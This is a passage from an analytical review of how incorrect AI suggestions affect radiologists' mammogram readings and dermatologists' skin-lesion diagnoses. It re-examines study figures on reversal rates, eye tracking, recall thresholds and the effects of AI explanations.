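Wrong estimates clearly harmed the early-stage residents' management decisions too. On the malignant cases, they chose the right next step in 23 of 25 readings when the estimate was correct and in 12 of 25 when it was too low. This experiment also had no unaided readings, so some of that drop may come from losing good advice rather than from being misled by bad advice.

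These residents' category choices were a poor predictor of their management decisions. They put only 44% of malignant cases with a correct estimate in the right category group, but chose the right management for 92%. They evidently arranged a biopsy for some patients whose lesions they had not rated as suspicious. Counting only category errors could therefore overstate the harm to patients when the readers are beginners.

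When the AI's estimate was wrong, the two groups together still put 93 of 150 cases in the right category group, but they chose the wrong management for 18 of those (19.4%). The paper concludes that trainees often remain independent when they categorise a lesion but defer to the AI when they decide on management. In support, it reports that the opposite combination, a wrong category with the right management, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations.

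The paper's totals contradict the 4.3%. If 18 of the 93 correctly categorised cases had the wrong management, the other 75 had the right one. Residents chose the right management in 101 cases, so 26 of these must have had a wrong category. That is 17% of the 150 cases, and more than the 18 with the right category but the wrong management. The totals are therefore no evidence that management is easier to sway than categorisation. It is also unclear whether the AI caused the 18 errors, because residents with correct estimates may also have chosen the wrong management for some lesions they had categorised correctly.

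The most surprising result is that wrong estimates hardly affected the advanced residents. The very experienced radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues had far more practice, yet they chose the right category less than half of the time after a wrong suggestion. The difference probably comes from the task. The residents read a written description of the lesion, so they had nothing to overlook, and a trained reader knows how to judge a mass described as having spiculated edges. A radiologist who looks at a mammogram has to find the mass and decide whether its edges are spiculated, and the AI's opinion can influence both steps.

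The AI's wrong estimates shown to the residents were also easier to spot than a category that is one step off. Advanced residents gave the wrong estimates a median confidence rating of 1 out of 5, compared with 5 for the correct ones. Early-stage residents gave them 3 and 4, respectively, so they had noticed a problem, but they had less knowledge to rely on instead of the AI.

### When the wrong estimate comes from a colleague

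Radiologists' opinions can also mislead their colleagues. Branch, Santana and Hegdé (2022), in *Biasing Influence of ‘Mental Shortcuts’ on Diagnostic Decision-Making*, tested this at conferences of the Radiological Society of North America. They showed radiologists a random computer-generated number between 0 and 100 and said it was another radiologist's estimate of the chance of cancer in the next mammogram. The participants gave an initial estimate before seeing the image, looked at it for up to a minute, and then gave a final estimate.

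The usual measure of performance in such tasks is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing yields 0.5. The 12 participants in the first study had a pooled AUC of 0.46. In the second study, 15 other radiologists sometimes saw the random number and sometimes saw a blank in its place. Their AUC was 0.71 without the number and 0.48 with it, which is not detectably different from guessing.

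Branch and colleagues describe performance without the number as highly accurate, which is generous for an AUC of 0.71. Readers at that moderate level have good reason to rely on a colleague because their own evidence is weak. By a rough calculation with Bayes' rule, a perfectly rational radiologist who believed the number and treated it as independent of what she saw would have an AUC of about 0.59, because estimates spread evenly from 0 to 100 change the odds of cancer far more than the image does for a reader at 0.71. Most of the fall would therefore occur without any bias. The measured values are lower still, which suggests that the participants gave the images too little weight, though each completed only 12 trials. If they assumed that the colleague had studied the same mammogram, the number would already reflect the image, and they had even less reason to count the image again.

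The experiment shows that a wrong suggestion can outweigh a radiologist's own reading even when it doesn't come from an algorithm. It does not show whether an AI would have been more or less persuasive, because no participant saw the same numbers with an AI label. The procedure may also have strengthened the effect. Participants had to give a first estimate when the number was their only information, and their final estimates stayed close to the first. Readers in the AI experiments looked at the mammogram before making any judgment.

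Branch and colleagues suggest that a clinician giving a second opinion should perhaps not know the first. In screening programmes with double reading, this would mean hiding the first radiologist's report from the second, for the same reason as hiding the AI's output. They call their result a proof of principle and expect weaker effects under most conditions. They also leave open whether the result extends to computer-aided detection, and whether radiologists would have noticed that the numbers were worthless if the series had been longer.

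## Cancers that the AI leaves unmarked

When the AI leaves a cancer unmarked, the radiologist has no AI assessment of the lesion to compare with the image, as she would if it had shown a wrong BI-RADS category. She also can't tell whether the software found nothing or gave the lesion a score slightly too low to display.

When the AI leaves a cancer unmarked, a reader may search less carefully, so that her eyes never reach the lesion or pass over it too quickly for her to recognise it. Or she may look straight at the lesion and feel some suspicion, but decide it is harmless because the software didn't mark it. An eye tracker can help distinguish these two errors because it records fixations, the short pauses in which the eye rests on one spot and takes in detail. If readers search less, they should make fewer fixations, with few or none on the cancer. If they see the lesion and dismiss it,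 they should fixate on it about as much as they would have unaided.

Another possibility is that readers recall fewer women whenever they work with AI, regardless of what it marks on a particular image. They would then miss more cancers, both marked and unmarked.

| | Less search | Lesion seen but dismissed | Fewer recalls in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixations on unmarked cancers | Fewer | About the same | About the same |
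| Recalls of unmarked cancers | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer |
| Recalls of marked cancers | Same or more | Same or more | Fewer |
| Recalls of healthy women with false marks | Same or more | Same or more | Fewer |

All three explanations predict more missed cancers among the unmarked ones, so a count of those misses can't decide between them.

### Ten screening readers and 14 missed cancers

The British study by Taib and colleagues is the most direct test so far. Working alone, its readers found 71% of the cancers that the AI left unmarked, but they found 39% when they used it. The ten readers came from the NHS Breast Screening Programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 examinations unaided and, six weeks later, the same 60 with commercial software from Lunit, while an eye tracker followed their gaze both times. The errors were the software's own, but the researchers chose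 the examinations so that it would make many. It marked 26 cancers correctly and missed 14. It also put false marks on the examinations of 14 healthy women and correctly left those of 6 others unmarked.

With only 14 cancers in the group that the AI missed, the percentages translate easily into cases. The median reader found 10 of the 14 alone and 5 or 6 with the AI. In the terms used earlier, N is 29% and W is 61%, which puts the reversal rate r at 45% or more. (These are medians, so the formula is only approximate.)

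Sensitivity seems to have fallen for all ten readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a p-value of 0.002 for the drop. If Taib and colleagues applied the exact form of their statistical test to the ten readers' scores, 0.002 is the lowest possible value, and it occurs only when all ten get worse. The small number of cancers is a bigger worry than the small number of readers. The test measures how consistently these readers did worse on these 14 cancers, but another 14 might have produced a much larger or smaller drop.

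Readers cleared more of the 14 healthy women with false marks when they used the AI than when they read without it. This is surprising, because simply following the AI would have led them to clear fewer. Median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, or from 3 of the 14 women to 5 or 6. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, concludes that radiologists handled the false marks well and maintained good specificity. That conclusion is too generous, since they still recalled 8 or 9 of the 14 women when using the AI.

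Working without AI, the median reader recalled 10 of the 14 women whose cancers the AI had missed, and 11 of the 14 healthy women it had falsely marked. Experienced readers thus did slightly worse than chance on these 28 examinations. The researchers had selected examinations that the software got wrong, and people evidently found many of the same ones misleading. Because of this overlap, the chance that both the software and a reader are wrong can't safely be estimated by multiplying their error rates.

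### Reliance on the AI or fewer recalls

The median figures for the 28 examinations add up to about 21 recalls without the AI and 14 with it. Recalling a third fewer women will lower sensitivity and raise specificity even if readers ignore the marks.

In a standard model of detection, each mammogram gives the reader some level of suspicion, and she recalls the woman if it exceeds a threshold. Suppose that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width among the 14 cancers and among the 14 healthy women. If the reader raises her threshold by two thirds of a standard deviation, her sensitivity falls from 71% to about 45% and her specificity rises from 21% to about 45%. Taib and colleagues measured 39% for both, so the model's predictions are about 6 points too high, which is less than the 7 points that one examination in 14 represents.

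A change in threshold would therefore nearly produce both results, even if readers did not rely on the marks at all. The fit is imperfect because the rise in specificity alone implies a shift of about half a standard deviation, which would have lowered sensitivity only to 51%. By this estimate, the threshold explains 20 of the 32 points of sensitivity that readers lost, and the missing marks explain the other 12. The reversal rate would then be about 24% (12 of 51) rather than 45%. But 12 points is less than two cancers, and the split assumes that the false marks had no effect on the readers.

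AuntMinnie describes a healthy woman on whose mammogram the software placed three marks, two with a score of 35 out of 100 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something for recall when they read the images alone, but only two did so with the AI. A score of 35 may have reassured some readers about a region that had worried them. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, warns that a score is not a probability. A 35% chance of cancer would be far more than enough to justify a recall, but a score of 35 out of 100 looks low.

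Readers may also have been worried about a different part of the breast from the one the software marked. The lack of a mark there would then have reassured them, just as it may have reassured them about the cancers. If so, the rise in specificity would reflect reliance on the AI, which would have helped with the healthy women but harmed the women with cancer. The readers recorded the regions that concerned them, so comparing those regions with the software's marks could test this explanation.

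The 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly would be the best evidence of whether readers raised their threshold or relied on the marks. If readers found 90% of these cancers unaided, a threshold higher by two thirds of a standard deviation would cut that to about 73%, a loss of four or five cancers. Readers who relied on the marks would have found at least as many as before. However, the conference abstract, Hall and AuntMinnie give accuracy only for the examinations that the AI got wrong.

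Taib and colleagues name the small number of unmarked healthy women as a limitation, but including more of them would not have shown whether readers were relying on the AI or recalling fewer women in general. Specificity should rise in that group either way. It would have been more useful to have some of the readers read the set a second time without AI, to show whether rereading alone raised their threshold for recall.

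There is some reason to expect a general shift in experiments like that of Taib and colleagues, in which two thirds of the women had cancer. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also used a set with far more cancers than real screening, and found that AI support lowered sensitivity by 7% and raised specificity by 28%. Without AI, their readers had found many more cancers, and cleared many fewer healthy women, than the radiologists who originally screened the same women. Readers who know that a test set contains many cancers seem to recall women very readily. The AI may move them back towards the threshold they already use in the clinic.

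The reader's reason for sending home the 14 women with missed cancers makes no difference to them, and it doesn't change W, which is 61%. The reason does matter for clinics, because a shift caused by the artificial test set would not carry over to them. A clinic could also correct a general shift by monitoring its recall rate, but monitoring would do little about a reader who trusts unmarked images in particular.

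### What the eye movements add

On cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. In a passage Hall quotes, Taib and colleagues interpret this as a sign of reduced search effort that led to undetected lesions. Pesapane makes the stronger claim that the eye tracking explained the mechanism, which was that "the visual search itself contracted."

The reduction in search was small, about one fixation in 14 over a 30-second reading. A crude model treats fixations as random, each with the same chance of landing on the cancer and revealing it. Under this model, a reader who finds 71% of cancers would still find about 69% if she made 6% fewer fixations. She would have to make 60% fewer for her detection rate to fall to 39%.

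Real search isn't random, and the missing fixation might have been the one that mattered. Fixations per second may also be the wrong measure, because a reader who looks around at her usual pace but stops after half the time has the same rate and has searched half as much. AuntMinnie reports a median reading time of 25 seconds for examinations without marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. This is consistent with readers spending less time on unmarked images, but the examinations with many marks may have contained more to look at. Comparing reading times with and without AI on the same 14 cancers would avoid this problem.

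The reported rates of roughly one fixation every two seconds are low, since the eye normally makes several a second when it scans a picture. AuntMinnie writes that the cameras recorded "maintained gaze over specific image areas", so the analysis probably left out many brief looks and looks outside those areas. It shows that readers paused slightly less often, either because they searched less or because they dismissed what they found more quickly.

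The accounts of the study agree that readers' pauses (fixations) were shorter with the AI, 0.54 seconds against 0.56, but disagree about which examinations this applied to. AuntMinnie reports the change for the cancers that the AI missed, and Pesapane likewise writes that readers dwelled for less time on those cases. The conference abstract reports it for the healthy women with false marks, as does Hall, who quotes Taib and colleagues describing a "quicker, more superficial review" of false marks. The abstract and the quotation come from the researchers themselves, so their version is very probably right. If it is, there is no evidence here that readers' pauses on the missed cancers were shorter, only that they were slightly less frequent.

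One result supports the explanation that readers relied on the AI. Taib and colleagues found that fixations changed only when the AI was wrong. If readers had been bored or had remembered the images, they should have paused less often on every kind of examination. The comparison is imperfect, though, because correct marks draw the eye to cancers, which could hide reduced search elsewhere in the same image, and only six examinations were correctly left unmarked.

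Small differences between sessions can also come from the equipment. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* was a pilot study of three radiologists who read chest X-rays with simulated marks. The researchers kept an examination only if the tracker had captured more than half of the gaze in both sessions. Two of the radiologists lost more data than the third, particularly in the second session. The researchers limited their main analysis to correct marks because they aimed to show that the measurements were feasible.

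To tell reduced search from dismissal, researchers would have to report what happened at the cancer itself, for example by separating the missed cancers that the reader never fixated from those she fixated but did not report. The answer matters for AI-second reading, which Pesapane recommends as the easiest protection against anchoring. A radiologist who completes her search before seeing the AI's output can't cut it short because of that output, but she can still find a faint lesion, see that the software has not marked it, and change her mind. In Pesapane and colleagues' experiment with shifted categories, readers gave up correct first answers in about a third of the AI-second readings.

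### Narrower search with better results

Searching less is not a fault in itself. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, by Gommers and colleagues, 12 radiologists were more accurate with AI and spent more time looking at lesions. The AI scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100. The researchers also measured how much of the breast each radiologist covered, counting any part within 2.5 degrees of visual angle of a fixation.

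*Sharper Screening* (2025) reports that readers spent extra time on suspicious regions and less time on the rest of the breast. Accuracy improved as measured by AUC, but RSNA reports no evidence of a difference in average sensitivity, specificity or reading time.

The AUC rose, so the radiologists must have been using information from the AI. Because the AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, merely recalling fewer women would have lowered sensitivity and raised specificity without changing the AUC. *Sharper Screening* also describes trends within the set toward higher sensitivity with AI on examinations the software rated very high-risk, and higher specificity on those it rated low-risk. These were only trends, but they fit reliance on the AI better than a general reluctance to recall, which would have reduced sensitivity in the high-risk group as well.

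The study is compatible with the one by Taib and colleagues, although it is often read as a reassuring counterpart. Its averages mostly reflect examinations on which the AI was right. A radiologist who concentrates on high-scoring regions will find more of the cancers that have high scores. If she also becomes readier to clear low-scoring examinations, she will be right about nearly all of them but will miss the cancers among them. Taib and colleagues used a set in which nearly a quarter of the examinations were low-scoring cancers, so they measured the harm from a habit that does more good than harm in the other study.

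Readers might search unmarked images less thoroughly simply because cancer is rarer among them, even if they had no opinion of the AI. Wolfe, a professor of ophthalmology and radiology at Harvard Medical School, points out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss more cancers when cancers are rarer. About 5 in 1,000 women in a screening queue have cancer. If the software marks 80% of cancers and leaves 90% of healthy women unmarked, only about 1 in 900 of the unmarked women has cancer, which makes it about four and a half times as rare among them as in the full queue.

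This would make the laboratory figures too optimistic. Two thirds of the women in the set had cancer, so even an unmarked image was worth a close look. If the software put no marks at all on the images where it missed a cancer, 14 of the 20 women without any marks had cancer.

### Which cancers go unmarked

The AI may not have left all of those images blank. Taib and colleagues write that it "failed to highlight the correct area", which would also describe a mark in the wrong place. A misplaced mark is a different suggestion from a blank image. It could draw the reader to healthy tissue and make her less inclined to search elsewhere, or it could prompt her to look again at the whole breast.

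Misplaced marks can also hide the AI's failures. If an evaluation checks only whether the software gave a high score to a breast with cancer, a mark on the wrong spot counts as a success. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025), in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, therefore scored a commercial product on 1,200 British mammograms both by breast and by lesion, checking the locations of the marks for the lesion score. They scored 1,258 trained human readers in the same two ways. A hospital that wants to know how often its readers face a cancer without a helpful mark needs the lesion score, because the breast score tends to overstate the software's performance.

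The harm done by an unmarked image depends on whether the reader would have found the cancer alone. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes 95 cancers, of which the AI missed 8 and at least one human first reader missed 15. The cancers the AI missed differed from those the readers missed. Seven of the AI's 8 were masses, and none was in a breast from the two densest categories. They were smaller than the average cancer in the group, at about 10 compared with 16 (presumably millimetres). The cancers that people missed were about average in size, but only 7 of the 15 were simple masses. Four showed up only as an asymmetry or an area of increased density, and 6 were lobular cancers, a type that made up 16% of the group.

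If AI systems tend to miss small masses and people tend to miss vague asymmetries, a reader who ignores the software has a good chance of catching the cancers it leaves unmarked. Being swayed by it is then more harmful, because she may miss cancers she would otherwise have caught. However, the numbers are small, and the selection of cases favours this conclusion. All 95 cancers were found at screening, so somebody had been able to see them. The group would not include cancers that neither people nor software could see, which are the cases that would show both failing together.

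### Marking more, or trusting less

Taib and colleagues recommend that manufacturers set their thresholds to leave fewer cancers unmarked, since readers seem able to dismiss false marks. They add that the total number of marks should not rise, because readers took longer over examinations that had many. These aims conflict, because unless the software itself improves, it can mark more cancers only by adding more marks overall.

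Lowering the threshold would also lead sensible readers to trust an unmarked image more. If software marks 80% of cancers and leaves 90% of healthy women unmarked, the absence of a mark divides the odds of cancer by 4.5. If a lower threshold let it mark 95% of cancers but leave only 70% of healthy women unmarked, the absence of a mark would divide the odds by 14. Readers could therefore miss a larger share of unmarked cancers even as the number of missed cancers falls. If readers miss 61% of unmarked cancers at the higher threshold, about 12 in every 100 cancers are missed by both the software and the reader. At the lower threshold, that number would be 5 in 100 even if readers missed every unmarked cancer.

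The lower threshold would also make the software mark 30 healthy women in 100 instead of 10, and readers could get used to dismissing marks. If they dismissed just 8 more of the 95 marked cancers, the whole gain from lowering the threshold would disappear.

Radiologists had a similar experience with computer-aided detection, or CAD, the older software that placed marks on mammograms. According to Pesapane, US regulators approved CAD, clinics adopted it widely and insurers paid for it, but large studies of routine screening later failed to find the expected benefit. He blames both how radiologists read alongside the software and how it was evaluated, though he cites no experiment that separates the two. Moberg's CAD experiment found no automation bias, which supports at least the claim that people can dismiss false marks. But the unfamiliar look of those marks can't help readers when the software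 marks nothing.

The two editorials that accompanied the study by Taib and colleagues propose different kinds of testing. Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna worries that radiologists who are used to good software will not notice when an update to the software or the mammography machine makes the software perform worse. She advises each institution to test its AI regularly on a separate set of local examinations. Nooshin Abbasi and Catherine Giess, of Brigham and Women's Hospital and Harvard Medical School, want evaluations to cover the complete diagnostic system and not only the algorithm. Clauser's test would show if the software had started to leave twice as many cancers unmarked, but a hospital would have to include its radiologists in the test to learn how many of those cancers they then miss.

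## Wrong diagnoses and probabilities in dermatology

A skin lesion fills the photograph a dermatologist judges, so wrong AI output can change her judgment but can hardly make her overlook the lesion. In a common experimental task, the image comes from a dermatoscope, a handheld magnifier with a built-in light, and the reader chooses among seven diagnoses. Melanoma and basal cell carcinoma are cancers. A third category combines actinic keratoses, which can turn into cancer, with carcinomas confined to the top layer of the skin. The other four are benign: moles (nevi), benign keratoses, dermatofibromas and vascular lesions.

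When an AI shows a probability for each diagnosis, two wrong suggestions can name the same diagnosis but differ greatly in how hard they are to resist. For a lesion that is actually a mole, the AI might give 60% to melanoma, 30% to a mole and 10% to the other five diagnoses combined. A reader who thought from the start that it was a mole can still find some support in the 30%, but she would find none if the AI gave melanoma 98%.

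### Faulty output misleads experts too

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest of the 12 experiments later reviewed in *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (Krakowski, Kim and colleagues, 2024). Its 302 readers came from 41 countries and included 169 dermatologists, 77 dermatology residents and 38 primary care physicians. They diagnosed images in batches of 28. For each image they answered alone, then saw one kind of support and could change their answer. The support was either the AI's seven probabilities, a single probability that the lesion was malignant, a set of similar images with known diagnoses, or information based on the judgments of a crowd of human readers.

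The seven probabilities raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%, according to the trade site HealthExec. The least experienced readers gained the most and changed their answers more often than experts did. Experts gained a little, and only when they had been unsure of their first diagnosis. Less experienced readers also gained more in other experiments. When Krakowski and colleagues pooled ten studies, AI support raised sensitivity by about 5 percentage points among dermatologists and 13 among clinicians with no dermatology training. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, 41 clinicians worked on the same seven diagnoses with a newer AI. Accuracy rose by 17% in the least competent group, 12% in the middle group and 6% in the most competent.

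Tschandl and colleagues also found that faulty AI output could mislead clinicians of every level, including experts. Experts can therefore lose accuracy with a bad system, even though they have the least to gain from a good one. Suppose an expert gains 2 points of accuracy when the AI works properly and loses 20 when it is faulty (both numbers are invented). Her average accuracy falls if the AI is faulty more than one time in 11.

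HealthExec quotes Tschandl and colleagues as advising experts to ignore the AI, or not use it, when they are confident in their first diagnosis. That would limit the harm, but experts can follow the advice only if they settle on a diagnosis before they see the AI's output. The advice also assumes that experts are usually right when they feel confident.

### Two answers to the same image

Tschandl and colleagues used AI-second reading, so the reversal rate mostly excludes changes caused by a reader's inconsistency between sessions. The design also links each change to the reader's confidence just before she saw the suggestion, so researchers can study when readers switch as well as how often.

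In *Do physicians value decision support?* (Dreiseitl and Binder, 2005), 52 dermatologists rated how malignant each of 25 lesions looked and recommended either removing it or leaving it. They then saw a computer system's rating and recommendation. They changed their diagnosis in 24% of the cases where the system disagreed with them. They switched less often when they had been confident, and the more experienced dermatologists switched slightly less often. They were as willing to follow advice to leave a lesion as advice to remove it.

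The 24% covers every disagreement, including those in which the system was right, so it is not a reversal rate. Two later experiments make it possible to separate those cases from the ones in which the system was wrong.

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper (2025) reports on 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience. They rated 24 lesions on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), then saw the AI's rating and could change their own. The researchers told them the AI was 80% accurate and planted errors on five randomly chosen images. The design follows an experiment by Vodrahalli, described in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), in which dermatologists revised their answers after advice from a model that was 83% accurate.

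In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied written advice. Forty-six physicians, nearly all past their specialist training, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions on dermatology. They then saw a language model's answer, with passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. The wrong answers were the model's own errors. The table gives the results of both experiments, with some counts for Chanda and colleagues worked out by subtraction.

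| | Küper | Chanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: errors before advice (N) | 546 of 1,115 (49%) | 44 of 92 (48%) |
| AI wrong: errors after advice (W) | 625 of 1,115 (56%) | 61 of 92 (66%) |
| AI wrong: right answers given up (r) | 82 of 569 (14%) | 17 of 48 (35%) |
| AI right: wrong answers corrected | 139 of 1,384 (10%) | 110 of 171 (64%) |
| AI right: right answers given up | 6 of 2,853 (0.2%) | 6 of 473 (1.3%) |

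Readers might change some answers on a second look even without advice. The last row partly addresses this weakness of the design, because readers almost never gave up a right answer when the AI agreed with it. Agreement probably made them more confident, so a group that answered twice without any AI would be a better check. Still, spontaneous changes would have to be far more common than in the last row to explain reversal rates of 14% and 35%.

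The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues followed the AI much more often than Küper's dermatologists, whether it was right or wrong. They also distinguished good advice from bad, accepting 64% of the AI's suggestions when it was right and they were wrong, and 35% when it was wrong and they were right. Küper concludes from how far the dermatologists moved their sliders that they also relied more on correct advice. In the table they seem to do the opposite, giving up 14% of right answers and correcting only 10% of wrong ones.

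The scoring may explain this. Küper counted any position from 41 to 60 as wrong. A dermatologist who moved from 65 to 58 on a melanoma was counted as giving up a right answer, although she still leaned toward malignant. One who started at 30 had to move above 60 before her answer counted as corrected. The 14% thus includes some readers who only became less sure.

Because the language model made its own errors, the study by Chanda and colleagues also shows how far the model and the physicians had trouble with the same questions. The physicians were wrong on 29% of all questions before they saw any advice, and the model was wrong in 12.5% of the readings. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 27 of the 736 readings. Both were wrong in 44 readings before the physicians saw the advice, 17 more than expected, because they had trouble with the same questions. The influence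 of the advice then added another 17, for a total of 61.

The same seems to be true of images. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) reports that dermatologists make more errors on the dermatoscopic images that neural networks misclassify. In Küper's experiment, by contrast, the wrong AI suggestions were assigned to images at random, so it must be chance that these images were harder than the rest (error rates without AI were 49% and 33%, respectively).

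### Confidence and experience

Dreiseitl and Binder, Tschandl and colleagues, and Küper all found that confident readers benefit less from the AI's advice or follow it less. In Küper's data this was mostly good, because dermatologists who showed confidence by placing the slider near either end were more often right and kept more of their right answers when the AI contradicted them. Küper found no significant evidence that confidence made them less likely to accept correct advice.

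Readers are less confident about difficult lesions, however, so confidence gives them little protection there. If an AI's natural errors also fall mainly on difficult lesions, readers will be least sure of themselves where the AI is most likely to be wrong. A reversal rate from randomly planted errors, like Küper's 14%, would then underestimate the rate for natural errors. Combining an r from planted errors with an N from cases that an AI really got wrong is therefore risky, although the data often allow no other calculation.

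Küper also found that dermatologists with more years of practice gave up fewer right answers, and presents this as contradicting Tschandl and colleagues. But experts can be misled less often than beginners and still be misled. The more surprising result is that experience made almost no difference to accuracy. Before seeing any advice, dermatologists with up to five years in the field were right on 63.5% of the images and the others on 64.1%. The experienced ones resisted bad advice better without being noticeably better at the task, so their resistance may come from a general distrust of the AI. They did report less trust in it, and were also less willing to accept its corrections. (Experienced mammogram readers likewise seemed less easily swayed, though in very small groups.)

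### Explanations make all advice more persuasive

Many designers hope that readers will catch more errors if the AI shows its reasons. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested this on 623 members of the public, who had to tell melanomas from moles. Each person judged 12 images with and without the AI, which was wrong on two. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four displays. The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

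| Display | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a language model's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The displays rank in the same order in both columns, so those that made people more likely to accept a correct prediction also made them more likely to accept a wrong one. For example, when the AI wrongly labeled an unusual mole a melanoma, the language model wrote that one half of the lesion did not match the other, which is a standard warning sign of melanoma. A layperson could easily believe this explanation.

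With ten correct predictions for every two wrong ones, the language model's explanations produced the largest overall gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone. If people kept responding the same way, the explanations would help more on average than the prediction alone until the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%. A developer who compares displays by average accuracy will therefore choose the explanations, even though they leave people worst off when the AI is wrong.

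Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians and describe the experienced ones as resilient to the AI's errors. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* goes further and reports that clinicians "were not tripped up by incorrect AI assistance". The experiment gives little support for this. The physicians had to type in a diagnosis from a wide range of skin diseases, and without AI their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. If their accuracy was similar on the images that the AI got wrong, they would have had few right answers for a wrong suggestion to change. Changing half of them would have lowered accuracy on those images by less than 6 points. Each physician also saw only two or three wrong suggestions, so the whole group would have had about 44 right answers that could change, divided among eight versions of the experiment.

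After wrong suggestions, both the physicians and the public did worse if they had seen the AI's output before making their own judgment than if they had judged first. The published version (Nature Medicine, August 2026) suggests having users commit to a first hypothesis before they see the AI's, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. Pesapane and colleagues found little difference between the two orders in their mammography experiment, so the benefit of answering first may depend on the task.

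Explanations can also increase trust without improving accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), 116 clinicians completed a three-part experiment. According to Küper, AI support made clinicians more accurate, but adding explanations did not improve accuracy further. In Küper's own experiment, dermatologists who trusted the AI more also abandoned more correct answers. An explanation that increases trust but not accuracy could therefore raise the reversal rate.

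In the study by Chanda and colleagues, switching was strongly associated with how physicians judged the model's citations. Before giving a final answer, the physicians rated whether each cited passage supported the model's answer. When the model was wrong and they had been right, they gave up their answer in 15 of 23 cases if they judged at least one passage supportive, and in 2 of 25 if they judged none supportive.

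Chanda and colleagues believe that a passage on the right topic can make a wrong answer look well founded. That is plausible, but physicians who already doubt their own answers may be more likely both to find a passage supportive and to switch answers. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that nobody varied the citations independently of the answers, and they propose an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or only match the topic.

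### When it is reasonable to follow a wrong suggestion

Like the radiologist who rightly trusts an unmarked image, a dermatologist can reason correctly and still adopt an AI's error. Suppose she thinks a lesion has a 70% chance of being a melanoma and is otherwise a mole. The AI classifies 80% of melanomas and 80% of moles correctly, its errors are independent of hers, and it labels this lesion a mole. Using Bayes' rule, she multiplies her odds of 7 to 3 by 0.2/0.8 and gets 7 to 12, or a 37% chance of melanoma. A mole is now the more likely diagnosis, so she should switch to it if she has to name one. If the lesion is a melanoma, she will have given up a right answer. With this AI, she should switch whenever it disagrees with her and she is less than 80% sure of her first answer.

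Küper's dermatologists were in nearly this position. They knew that the AI was 80% accurate, and its errors were independent of theirs because the study placed them on random images. On their own, the dermatologists were right about 64% of the time, so if their confidence matched their accuracy, they can't have been 80% sure very often. By a rough calculation, they must have been less than 80% sure of at least 40% of their right answers. An ideal reader would have given these up when the AI contradicted her, but the dermatologists gave up 14%. Counting some of the middling answers as right would raise their unaided accuracy and lower the ideal figure, but even at 70% accuracy it would be 24%. On average, then, they relied on the AI too little. They got 65% right after seeing its suggestions, and would have got 79% right by copying them.

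The physicians who saw citations also relied on the model less than would have been best for their scores. In 219 readings, either the physician or the model was right at first, but not both. The model was right in 171 of these and the physicians' final answers were right in 141, so they would have done better by always switching to the model's answer. Their attention to citations was also reasonable, since the model was right in 84% of these disagreements when they saw support and in 67% when they saw none. But they could not have known these figures, and a doctor responsible for a decision has good reason to be wary of an unsupported answer.

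A missed melanoma is much worse than an unnecessary scar, so the dermatologist may remove a lesion that is probably benign. If she removes any lesion with more than a 10% chance of melanoma, she should still remove this one, which has a 37% chance. With that threshold, the AI's label is a reason to leave a lesion only if she put the chance below about 31% before seeing the label. Even if she is right to change her diagnosis, she could therefore be wrong to cancel the excision, and an experiment that asks only for the diagnosis would not detect that mistake.

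The argument also depends on the AI being as accurate on lesions like this one as it is overall. If it is right on only 60% of them, the same calculation gives a 61% chance of melanoma, and she should keep her diagnosis. Accuracy can be well below 80% on ordinary cases. HealthDay's *Performance of AI, Human Readers Compared for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* describes a test on 1,117 cases meant to represent everyday practice. Three AI models scored between 56.7% and 72.2%, while experts with more than ten years' experience scored 74.2%.

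A single accuracy figure can also hide a deliberate bias toward caution. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* examined 1,230 lesions seen in specialist clinics after an AI assessment. The AI was highly sensitive to skin cancer, but it had given the diagnosis later confirmed in the laboratory in only 28.6% of cases. Its designers had made it cautious, so it might label a lesion melanoma when the chance of melanoma was 5%. A "melanoma" label from such a system is therefore weak evidence of the disease, though a "benign" label can be strong evidence that the lesion is harmless.

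A count of errors after wrong advice cannot by itself show that readers rely too much on the AI. Researchers could ask each reader for a probability before and after the advice, then compare the change with what the AI's accuracy on similar lesions justifies. They could also tell one group of readers that the AI is 60% accurate and another that it is 95% accurate. If both groups followed it equally often, they would not be taking its accuracy into account. Stronger evidence would be dermatologists cancelling excisions after having been fairly sure of melanoma, because no plausible accuracy would justify many such decisions.

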